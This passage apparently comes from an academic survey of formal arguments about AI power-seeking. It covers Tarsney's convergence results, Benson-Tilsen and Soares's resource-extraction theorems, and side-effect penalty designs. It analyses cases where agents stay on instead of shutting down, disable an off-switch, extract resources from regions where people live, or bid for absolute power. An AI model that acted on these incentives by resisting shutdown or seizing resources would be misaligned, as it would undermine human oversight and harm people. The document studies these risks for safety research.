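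An agent can have reason to change her desires even if she doesn't value change for its own sake. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Each press makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one makes her want to press the left-hand button again. If she never presses the left-hand button, she keeps her goal but does nothing to achieve it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues more generally that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

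### One plan against many

The third bias favours choices that lead to more choices later. It appears when Sia faces a series of decisions, which she could handle in two ways. A *resolute* chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if abandoning it would later serve her better. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what her later self would do and takes that as given when deciding what to do now. For a resolute chooser, adopting a plan is just another act, so given any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

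Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days. She can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next, until the last day, when she has to take the prize on offer. She has ten plans, one for each prize. If her values for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each plan is best with probability 1/10. Waiting on the first day leaves nine of these plans open, so she waits with probability 9/10, even though none of the nine is individually more likely to be best than taking the first prize. A sophisticated Sia waits with the same probability here, since she compares the first prize with the best of the others.

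A commenter on a draft of the paper argued that most random agents would acquire technology and resources early on, because these give them more control over the future. Gallow replied that two biases compete here, because more plans begin that way but those plans also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger, but he was confident that a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two plans. The commenter answered that this was irrelevant, since nearly all the best plans could still begin with improving one's technology.

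The commenter then suggested a case in which better technology gives the agent no more choices but lets it make larger changes to the world. On Gallow's assumptions, larger changes are no advantage, because Sia's value for one world is independent of her values for similar worlds. If an agent instead tends to value similar worlds similarly, larger changes give it a better chance of reaching a world it likes much more than its current one. The case for acquiring technology may therefore depend on how an agent's values for different worlds are related, which an observer can't infer just from not knowing what those values are.

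Having more choices can also conflict with staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death, and faces the same choice each time she survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, ten of her eleven plans begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, her chance of surviving is about 47 per cent.

### Why none of the biases holds for every desire

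Gallow mostly considers what he calls *grand world* decisions, in which each world includes a record of what Sia chose, so two different acts can't lead to the same world. He thinks real decisions are like this. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, she may not want to take time away from her calculations to acquire resources.

He proves that for every act in such a decision, infinitely many desires make that act better than all the others. One such desire gives a higher number to every world in which Sia performs the act and a lower number to the rest. If all these desires are admissible, it is indeterminate whether she will choose the more certain act, keep her desires or wait for a later prize. The biases can still guide an observer who thinks Sia has a definite but unknown desire and accepts Gallow's assumptions about how that desire is drawn.

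Universal claims are possible in a *small world* decision, in which different acts can lead to the same world. Suppose that for each world, Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about, and that she also has one uncertain act that might lead to any of them. She will not choose the uncertain act, whatever her desires, unless she values every world equally, because the act that brings about her favourite world is better. Sia has a kind of power here, since she can bring about any world she likes.

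### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney studies power of this kind using *decision trees*. At some points in a tree the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of *outcomes*. A strategy, which may include random choices, gives each outcome a probability, and this assignment is a *lottery*. The agent's goal is a utility function over outcomes, and the agent maximises expected utility. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney doesn't assume that utility is a sum of rewards collected along the way.

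His *random agent* draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. First, shuffling a function's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely the function is. Second, every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. Third, the *uniform* functions, which value all outcomes equally, have probability zero. The distribution can otherwise take any form, so the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. If two branches have equal expected utility, the agent picks one at random.

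Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence for any way of ranking branches by power:

- Weak convergence means that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two branches as the other.
- Strict convergence means that it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch.
- Absolute convergence means that it chooses the higher-ranked branch with probability 1.

Each grade has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

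### Four ways to have more power

On this approach, a branch gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider", and in Propositions 1 to 4 he proves how strongly each one converges. The last column of the table uses the stricter standard.

| Relation | What the more powerful branch offers | How often a random agent chooses it | Under every non-uniform utility function |
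|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | all the lotteries of the other branch, and more | more than half the time | at least as good |
| Interiority | all the lotteries of the other branch, with room to improve on them in every direction | with probability 1 | better |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | at least half the time | no guarantee |
| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | more than half the time | no guarantee |

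Inclusion is the mixture test for dominance, applied to lotteries instead of visit distributions. If one branch leads to outcome x and the other lets the agent choose between x and y, taking the second branch is optimal under every utility function, as moving to the hub was.

A random agent may still be only slightly more likely to take that branch, because it often has no use for the extra option. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes and the distribution nearly always gives one of them utility 1 and the rest 0. The agent is then usually indifferent between x and y, and it takes the branch with the choice only about 50.05 per cent of the time. That branch is still optimal for every utility function, even though the agent is barely more likely to take it.

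Interiority guarantees a gain. In an invented example, one branch leads to x, y or z with probability ⅓ each. The other lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leaves ¼ for each of the others. An agent that chooses its favourite outcome gains

¼ × (its highest utility − its average utility),

which is positive unless all three utilities are equal. Tarsney proves that interiority always has this effect. The converse also follows from standard facts about convex sets. If even one lottery of the weaker branch lies on the edge of the stronger branch's range, or outside it, some non-uniform goal does at least as well with the weaker branch. So when all non-uniform utility functions are admissible, interiority is exactly what it takes for one branch to be better under every one of them.

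"With probability 1" is a weaker claim than "under every utility function". If an agent's utilities for x and y are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they differ with probability 1, yet infinitely many utility functions give x and y the same value. Any of these would be an exception if it were admissible. Absolute convergence allows fewer exceptions because it must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. For any particular non-uniform function, some of these distributions give it positive probability, so the only possible exceptions are the uniform functions, which value everything equally. Tarsney remarks that he could have ruled these out, since a system with such a function seems to have no final goals. If an agent's goal is unsettled, some feature of the agent must rule out the uniform functions, or "it will take the more powerful branch" is indeterminate.

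The difference between inclusion and interiority matters when gaining power is risky. Tarsney points out that an agent with any non-uniform goal will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority. Suppose that in the invented example, the route to the more powerful branch has a probability p of ending immediately in z. This route is still better under every non-uniform goal if p is below 1/9. As p rises, the other branch first becomes better under a goal for which x and y are equally good and z is worse. With inclusion alone, any risk makes the other branch better under some goal.

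### Relabelled outcomes

Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority rarely hold in practice, because most actions rule out something that another action leaves possible. His two permuted relations are easier to satisfy because, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, a branch can count as more powerful if it offers a copy of the other branch's lotteries with different outcomes substituted.

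Permuted inclusion is enough only for weak convergence. In his counterexample, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of ⅓, ½ and ⅙ and the other with ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives the agent more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. Only agents that would have gone down anyway choose the additional lottery.

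Under permuted interiority, a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful branch, but that branch still isn't better for every goal. Suppose one branch lets an agent secure x, secure y or accept an equal chance of x, y and z. The other gives it x with probability 0.1, y with probability 0.3 and z with probability 0.6. Swapping x and z in the second branch's lottery puts it inside the range spanned by the first branch's options, so a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch. But an agent that values only z does better with the second branch, where it gets z with probability 0.6 instead of at most ⅓.

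If an agent's goal is unknown, the likelihood that it will seek power may be all that matters. Tarsney writes that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But if the agent's goal is unsettled, and valuing only z is one admissible way to make it precise, the prediction that the agent will take the more powerful branch is indeterminate.

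### Why power has no complete ranking

Many pairs of branches don't stand in any of the four relations. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that when there are three or more outcomes, no complete ranking can be weakly convergent while its strict comparisons are strictly convergent. This rules out a numerical measure of power that ranks every pair and meets both conditions.

With three outcomes, one branch lets the agent remove any one of them, leaving the other two with probability ½ each. The other branch lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ⅗, leaving ⅕ for each of the others. Which branch is better depends on how much the agent values its second-best outcome relative to the best and the worst.

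| Goal | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: utilities of 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 | remove |
| Hard to please: utilities of 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | boost |

A random agent will almost certainly remove an outcome if the distribution nearly always produces easily pleased agents, and will almost certainly boost one if it nearly always produces agents that are hard to please. Both distributions can treat the three outcomes alike and meet all of Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two branches, including a tie, fails for at least one of the distributions.

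An agent whose utilities are 1, ⅓ and 0 is indifferent between the two branches. If the middle utility is any higher, removing an outcome is better. When the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, removing an outcome is better with probability ⅔, but that probability depends on the distribution.

Tarsney considers one measure that doesn't need a distribution over goals. It is the average, across all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability that the agent could give to each set. For the two branches above, it is about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for boosting one. So the measure ranks removing above boosting, which is wrong for every agent that values exactly one outcome.

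This example also limits the earlier result that a set of goals closed under permutation can't be unanimous. Unlike Pac-Man's options, both branches here treat all the outcomes alike, so shuffling a goal's utilities among the outcomes never changes which branch is better. If every admissible goal gives utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two, "the agent will boost an outcome" is true under all of them, even if it is indeterminate which one. We can predict the agent's choice without knowing which outcome it values, as long as we know how many outcomes would satisfy it.

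### Death as a lottery or as an outcome

Tarsney argues that survival is usually an example of greater power. An agent can't influence the world after it has been destroyed, so it is left with only one lottery. With "a modicum of idealization", he supposes that the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival then gives the agent more power in the sense of inclusion, and typically in the sense of interiority too.

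A hypothetical gardening robot can shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, the garden will flourish with probability 0.3, grow wild with probability 0.5 and die with probability 0.2. If it stays on, it can move up to 0.1 of probability from any one outcome to another. Staying on therefore lets a robot that cares only about the garden raise its expected utility by 0.1 times the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. This gain is positive for every goal that doesn't value all three outcomes equally, including the goal of killing the garden.

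The robot doesn't have to be able to reproduce its absence exactly by doing nothing. If its presence alone lowered the chance of flourishing by two percentage points, it could easily make up the difference. But the strict advantage can disappear if shutting down would make one of the results certain or impossible. If the garden could never die once the robot was off, a robot whose only goal was to keep the garden alive would gain nothing by staying on. Tarsney allows for such cases, in which the lottery after shutdown lies on the edge of what the robot could achieve by staying on.

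Turner and colleagues instead model death as a state, to which a reward function can assign any value. We can do the same in the robot's decision tree by letting each outcome record whether the robot is on or off as well as what happens to the garden. Suppose the robot must stay on for good if it doesn't shut down now. Staying on then rules out every outcome in which it is off. If its utility function assigns 1 to being off and 0 to being on, shutting down is optimal, no matter how much the robot could do for the garden. So if all utility functions over these outcomes are admissible, "staying on is optimal" is indeterminate.

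If the robot can still shut down later with the same result, and doesn't care about the delay, staying on for now is like moving to the hub. But this supports only the prediction that the robot has no need to shut down yet. A robot whose goal is to be off would still shut down eventually.

Whether survival is best under every admissible goal therefore depends on whether any of those goals can value the agent's existence or non-existence for its own sake. Describing death only as a lottery over what happens to the rest of the world assumes that none can. That may be true of a particular robot, but someone has to show it from facts about the robot, because leaving outcomes out of the description doesn't change what the robot's goal might be.

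Information raises the same issue. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and an agent can look behind both for free before opening one. If it doesn't look, it gets the prize with probability ½. If it looks, it can guarantee either getting the prize or avoiding it, so looking is better under every goal that isn't indifferent to the prize. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. But Gallow notes that Sia might prefer not to know what the future brings, in which case looking isn't free.

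### Is the result trivial?

Gallow warns that one can define power in a way that guarantees it is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles without drawbacks. Defining power as having more options avoids this problem, but power in this sense isn't always useful. More options take longer to consider, and having more options than other people may cause resentment.

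Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not tautologies, and that the power he defines doesn't depend on the agent's particular ends. He also thinks the results are useful because they show that an agent may make a sacrifice or take a risk for greater power, and because they bring together more specific claims about survival and information. He is less confident about money, energy and computing power, because supposing that these help with every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation. He compares power in these senses to free information, which almost never exists but is still useful to study.

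Inclusion seems more open to the charge of triviality than interiority does. An agent that gains an option and loses nothing can't be worse off, but this rarely applies to real choices, which usually involve some loss. With interiority, it isn't obvious in advance that agents with quite different goals would all accept a risk of just under 1/9 in the earlier example. That prediction depends on the range of lotteries the two branches offer, so it could be false in a different tree.

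It also applies only to costs that appear among the outcomes. Gallow discusses the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would be more likely to pursue resources because acquiring them would cost it little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the agent's costs low already assumes something about its desires. Tarsney similarly accepts that absolute convergence would fail if agents could be arbitrarily averse to seeking power.

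### Absolute power

An agent has *absolute power* if it can bring about any outcome it chooses with probability 1. It can then obtain any possible lottery, so its position is at least as good as any other under every utility function. Tarsney argues that, for this reason, the incompleteness of his rankings matters less for agents with a good chance of reaching absolute power.

Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. Suppose there are three outcomes and an agent can give any one of them a probability of 98 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. This is better under every non-uniform goal than any position in which all three outcomes always keep a probability of more than 1 per cent. Under some goals, though, being able to remove an outcome completely is better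 still. An agent that only wants to avoid outcome z gets an expected utility of 1 by removing it, but only 0.99 from nearly absolute power.

The prediction is less secure if the agent might fail. Suppose an agent can settle for raising the probability of one of three outcomes, x, y or z, to ⅗, leaving the others at ⅕ each, or make a bid for absolute power that leads to z if it fails. If the bid succeeds with a probability above ⅘, it is better under every non-uniform goal. If that probability is 0.7, the bid is still better for an agent that values only x, since settling gives it only a ⅗ chance of x. But an agent that is happy with either x or y does better to settle, which gives it a ⅘ chance of getting one of them. If both goals are admissible, it is indeterminate whether the agent will make the bid.

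Tarsney expects his results to be much less informative in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power. Seeking more power usually brings serious risks and rules out some attractive possibilities, such as a quiet private life. An agent that already expects a good outcome also has less reason to take those risks.

Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe require agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed, not just to have a general tendency to seek power. He observes that most people pursue money to some extent, but very few seek total control over everyone else, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

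An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them could bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also have reason to take it from others.

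## Goals that penalise change or acquisition

Whether an agent takes resources from others depends partly on what it wants to happen where those resources are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) study this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a model universe divided into separate regions, one of which could be where people live.

### A universe of regions

At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It also has a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use resources up or produce new ones. Regions affect each other only through the pool. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum:

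U = U₁(state of region 1) + U₂(state of region 2) + …

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. It may still want the region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if the plan has no lasting cost in resources and produces at least one new resource. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later pay it back. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. They prove three theorems:

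- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy isn't using elsewhere. Then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- Theorem 2: Suppose also that the extracted resources let the agent do better in the other regions than it ever could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
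- Theorem 3: The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the difference between its highest and lowest scores for the region.

Under Theorem 1, taking the resources is an optimal choice, but leaving them may be equally good. Theorems 2 and 3 rule out leaving them. Each theorem holds for every goal that meets its conditions, so if every admissible goal meets the conditions of Theorem 2 or Theorem 3, "the agent will extract resources from this region" is super-true. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to do this, but their model has no measure of how many goals meet the conditions.

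Suppose an agent makes chairs in one region, and a forest grows in another. The agent can make 10 chairs without the wood and 14 with it, and each chair is worth 1. It cuts the trees down if it is indifferent to the forest, or if its scores for the forest differ by at most 3, because the wood is worth 4. But if an untouched forest is worth 5 more than any other state of the forest, the agent leaves it alone, for a total of 15 rather than 14. If it is unsettled how much the agent values an untouched forest, "it will cut the trees down" is super-true when the admissible values run from 0 to 3, and indeterminate when they run from 0 to 5.

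An agent can care a great deal about the forest and still clear it. If it badly wants a car park there, its scores for the region differ widely, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply, but it cuts down the trees anyway. Easily satisfied goals are a different exception. An agent that wants ten chairs and no more gains nothing from the wood, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply either, and cutting down the trees is at most one of its optimal choices.

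Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer the suggestion that a powerful agent would ignore people because space has far more energy than Earth. They point out that energy from Earth would add to the rest, so an indifferent agent would leave it only if collecting it took more energy than it yielded. This seems right for an agent that can always use more energy, but it doesn't apply to one that wants the Earth left as it is. They explicitly exclude agents that place intrinsic value on the region where people live, though they doubt that even this would make the region safe.

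### The Bit Universe

Their doubt comes from a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region contains a fixed number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximise the weighted total of 1s, where each region has a weight of zero or more.

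If the agent gives region h a weight of zero, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all but at most one of h's bits to turn 0s elsewhere into 1s. If h has a positive weight, the agent sets some of h's bits to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that whatever the agent's values are, "it does not leave region h alone".

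Even this model has a small exception. If every bit in h is already a 1 and h has the highest weight of all, burning a bit there can gain only a less valuable 1 elsewhere, so the agent leaves h untouched. A larger limitation is that all the goals in the example reward 1s. The general model also allows a goal that rewards one exact pattern of bits in h, including the pattern there now.

Suppose h has ten bits, none of them X, and the agent cares more about getting one particular pattern there than about everything else combined. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns, each corresponding to a different goal. An agent that wants one of the 1,024 patterns with no X won't burn anything in h. An agent that wants one of the other 58,025 has to burn at least one bit there, provided it can get any extra energy it needs from other regions. About 98.3 per cent of these goals therefore favour taking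 energy from h, even though all of them put h first. Exactly one goal favours leaving h as it is, and if that goal is admissible, "it will take energy from h" is not super-true.

### A price on acquiring

A goal can also penalise acquiring resources, wherever they come from. In another invented example, an agent can either keep its present outcome or acquire access to nine others and take whichever it values most. Its values for all ten outcomes are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, but it subtracts a penalty p from any outcome it reaches by acquiring.

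If the present outcome is worth x, the agent acquires when the best of the other nine is worth more than x + p. This has a probability of 1 − (x + p)⁹ as long as x + p is below 1, and zero otherwise. Averaging over x gives the share of goals that favour acquiring:

(1 − p) − (1 − p¹⁰)/10.

The share is 90 per cent with no penalty, 70 per cent at a penalty of 0.2, about 50 per cent at 0.4 and 40 per cent at 0.5. A moderate penalty on acquisition can therefore turn a nine-to-one majority into a minority.

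"The agent will acquire" is not true under every goal even without a penalty, because one goal in ten ranks the present outcome first. A larger penalty adds more exceptions. Once the penalty is above 1, it outweighs any difference in value between outcomes, so acquiring is not the best choice under any goal. If every admissible goal has a penalty that large, "the agent will keep what it has" is super-true, even though acquiring would open up nine times as many outcomes.

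Turner and colleagues derive their majorities from symmetries in the environment. The penalty leaves the environment unchanged, with nine outcomes available by acquiring and one by keeping, but it breaks a symmetry among the goals. Swapping the values of two outcomes may no longer turn a goal that favours keeping into one that favours acquiring. Suppose the present outcome is worth 0.7 and the best of the others 0.6. Without a penalty, the agent keeps what it has, and swapping the two values makes it acquire. With a penalty of 0.2 on acquiring, it compares 0.7 with 0.4 before the swap and 0.6 with 0.5 after it, so it keeps what it has both times.

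We could instead shuffle the values after subtracting the penalty. If there is a single best outcome, the present outcome would then come first in only one variant in ten, and the majority would return. But some of these variants give a penalised value to the present outcome and an unpenalised value to an outcome that the agent has to acquire, so they no longer penalise all acquisitions equally. A theorem about all reward functions includes these variants. If the facts about an agent determine that it dislikes acquiring by 0.5, these variants are not admissible, and the relevant share under the example's assumptions is 40 per cent.

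### Shuffling a preference for things as they are

The simplest reward function that penalises change gives 1 to the present state and 0 to every other state. In an environment with 1,000 states, shuffling the rewards among the states produces an orbit of 1,000 reward functions. Of these, 999 reward a state other than the present one and so give an agent a reason to change something.

The same happens to more gradual goals. Suppose ten states lie in a row, starting with the present one, and the reward falls with each step away from it. The ten rewards can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways. The present state keeps the highest reward in a tenth of them, but the reward still falls with every step in only one of them. A shuffled variant of a conservative goal is therefore usually not conservative.

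Researchers have tried to build such goals deliberately. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner presents *attainable utility preservation*, a method that lets an agent pursue a task but penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a task reward R and a list of auxiliary reward functions. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could achieve if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

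Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward,

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the total that the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and dividing by it removes the effect of the units.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, and could score 4 and 6 on them if it did nothing. Taking a toolbox would raise these scores to 7 and 8. The penalty for taking it is 3 + 2 = 5, which is divided by the scale, 10, and multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, taking the toolbox reduces the agent's reward by 0.335. The agent will take it if that adds 0.5 to its task reward, but not if it adds only 0.2. Breaking a tool so that the scores fell from 4 and 6 to 1 and 4 would reduce the reward by the same amount, because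 gains and losses count equally in the formula.

Turner tested the method on agents in small grids, where five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that later work in much larger environments needed only one. He also admitted that when he wrote the original paper, he didn't know why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect things that people care about, and he began his research on power to find out.

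In most of these grids, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can't achieve anything on the auxiliary goals after that, so the penalty for finishing equals the scale, and finishing is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, because the aversion outweighs everything it could gain from its task, as a penalty above 1 does in the example with ten outcomes.

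An orbit preserves this aversion if we shuffle only the task reward and then recalculate the penalty, because every variant still penalises large changes in ability. The aversion can be lost if we instead shuffle the adjusted rewards among states and actions, since doing nothing can then receive the reward originally assigned to taking the toolbox.

### When goals are about histories

Attainable utility preservation scores the agent's actions as well as the states they lead to. Turner has examined what happens to the majorities when goals can score actions and whole histories. In a reduced version of his example, an agent watches a screen with four pixels, all initially off, and flips one pixel at each of four steps. If it flips the first pixel first, the screen freezes and its later actions have no visible effect, which Turner treats as a kind of death. Starting with the second pixel instead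 leaves the agent in control.

| What a goal can score | Possible results after freezing | Possible results after staying in control | Share of variants that favour control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| The sequence of screens and actions | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

The shares assume that all the results have different values. The first row has only eight final screens because four flips always leave an even number of pixels on. In the second row, each of the 4³ = 64 ways to make the last three flips produces a different sequence of screens, so the majority is larger. But an agent with a frozen screen can still press buttons, and the goals in the third row can depend on which ones it presses, so freezing has as many possible results as staying in control. Turner shows that in a deterministic environment like this one, every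 orbit splits evenly. Optimal behaviour for a randomly drawn goal of this kind would tend to look like random button-pressing.

A commenter compared the contrast with an experiment in which chess programs gave each position a random score. Programs that looked further ahead beat those that looked fewer moves ahead. A move that left many legal moves open was more likely to lead to the highest score, so the programs that looked further ahead tended to keep their pieces mobile, which is useful in real chess. A program that looks only one move ahead picks a move at random, so it does not favour mobility.

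The first two rows of the table support a claim about most goals, but the third does not, and none supports a claim about every goal. The third row matters here because a goal that penalises seizing something, but not having it, must depend on how the agent got it. If we include that goal by allowing every possible goal about actions, we also allow goals that reward arbitrary strings of button presses, and the general tendency towards power disappears. People have replied that the tendency should still appear in practice, because the goals anyone would want to give an agent have much more structure than this. They may well be right, although a rule against taking what belongs to others also has plenty of structure.

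### Using power to prevent change

One might object that an agent that dislikes change would want power after all, because power would help it to stop other people and natural processes from changing things. Whether this is right depends on what the agent compares the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the two choices that a designer of such a goal must make. The agent receives

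task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it.

An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. It lets the person eat when there is no penalty, but when it is penalised for changes from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. This supports the objection, since an agent with such a goal has a reason to control everyone who might alter the world.

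A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all along. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. An invented example shows how far the two baselines can differ. The tide will destroy a sandcastle with probability 0.8 unless an agent takes over the pumps on the beach, which lowers the probability to 0.1. Losing the castle counts as a change of size 1, and taking over the pumps as a change of size 0.3.

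If change is measured from the starting state, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.8 and taking the pumps has one of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent takes them. If change is measured from what would have happened under inaction, doing nothing has no penalty. Taking the pumps then has an expected penalty of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, because a castle that stands when it would have fallen also counts as a deviation, so the agent leaves the pumps alone. If it is unsettled which baseline the agent's goal uses, "it will take over the pumps" is indeterminate, even though every admissible goal penalises change.

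The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

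A third baseline avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step, from the agent's current state. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, and afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline. But this baseline can also stop an agent from cleaning up after itself. Filan described an agent that opens a door to leave a house. If it now does nothing, the wind will blow in and break a vase. The default therefore includes the broken vase, and the agent leaves the door open because it would be penalised for closing it. Turner replied that he knew of no clean way to distinguish the wind from people's reactions to what an agent has done, which the agent should not try to prevent.

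How the agent measures deviation matters as well. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. It counts only losses, so an agent can gain any amount of power without a penalty. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, also counts gains. Turner compared four versions of it, using agents with accurate models of their surroundings, and tested whether the agents would disable an off-switch, stop a pallet on its way to a person, or put a rescued vase back on a belt.

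| What the penalty counts | Baseline | Disables the off-switch | Stops the pallet | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Doing nothing at this step | no | no | no |
| Gains and losses | The starting state | yes | yes | no |
| Gains and losses | Doing nothing all along | no | no | yes |
| Losses only | Doing nothing at this step | yes | no | no |

An agent penalised only for losing ability disables the off switch, because staying on doesn't reduce its ability to do anything. Penalising gains as well discourages this, because escaping a shutdown that would otherwise have happened is a large change in ability.

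Other designs reward ability directly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues) gives an agent an additional reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Such an agent avoids breaking things because it values its options, which is closer to being attracted to power than to being averse to it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training agents that do not intend to affect some delicate part of the world. It distinguishes this from trying not to influence that part and from trying to keep it constant. Of the three, only trying to keep it constant gives an agent a reason to restrain everyone else.

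The objection therefore applies to some goals that oppose change, but not all. An agent that penalises its own gains in power, and accepts whatever would have happened in its absence, has no reason to seize power to preserve anything. If one such goal is admissible and its penalty is large enough, the prediction that the agent will seek power is not super-true.

### Is aversion as likely as attraction?

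An aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence, but Tarsney doubts that it affects weak or strict convergence. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no reason to think an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it.

The example with ten outcomes can test this reply. An agent that is attracted to acquiring adds a bonus to each outcome that it reaches that way. With a bonus of size b between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour acquiring is

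1 − (1 − b)¹⁰/10.

| Size of the penalty or bonus | Share with a penalty | Share with a bonus | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 99.99% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When penalties and bonuses of the same size are equally common, the overall share of agents that acquire is at least half. This follows from a swap argument like the one behind the orbit majorities. The best of nine new outcomes is at least as likely to beat the present one by more than any given amount as to fall short of it by more than that amount. So agents that acquire despite a penalty are at least as common as agents that refuse despite a bonus.

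Tarsney's reply therefore succeeds for the claim that an agent is at least as likely to acquire as not. For acquisition to be *more* likely than not, some agents' aversion or attraction to it must be weak enough for differences between outcomes to matter. If every agent's aversion or attraction outweighs all those differences, exactly half of the agents acquire, and having nine outcomes instead of one does not change this.

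The reply also depends on our not knowing whether to expect aversion or attraction, though it can still hold given some evidence of aversion. With penalties and bonuses of 0.5, a majority of agents still acquires until averse agents outnumber attracted ones by about five to one. With penalties and bonuses of 1, that majority disappears as soon as averse agents outnumber attracted ones. If a designer adds a penalty for side effects, we have a reason to expect aversion. Training that repeatedly rewards an agent for gathering resources might give us a reason to expect attraction.

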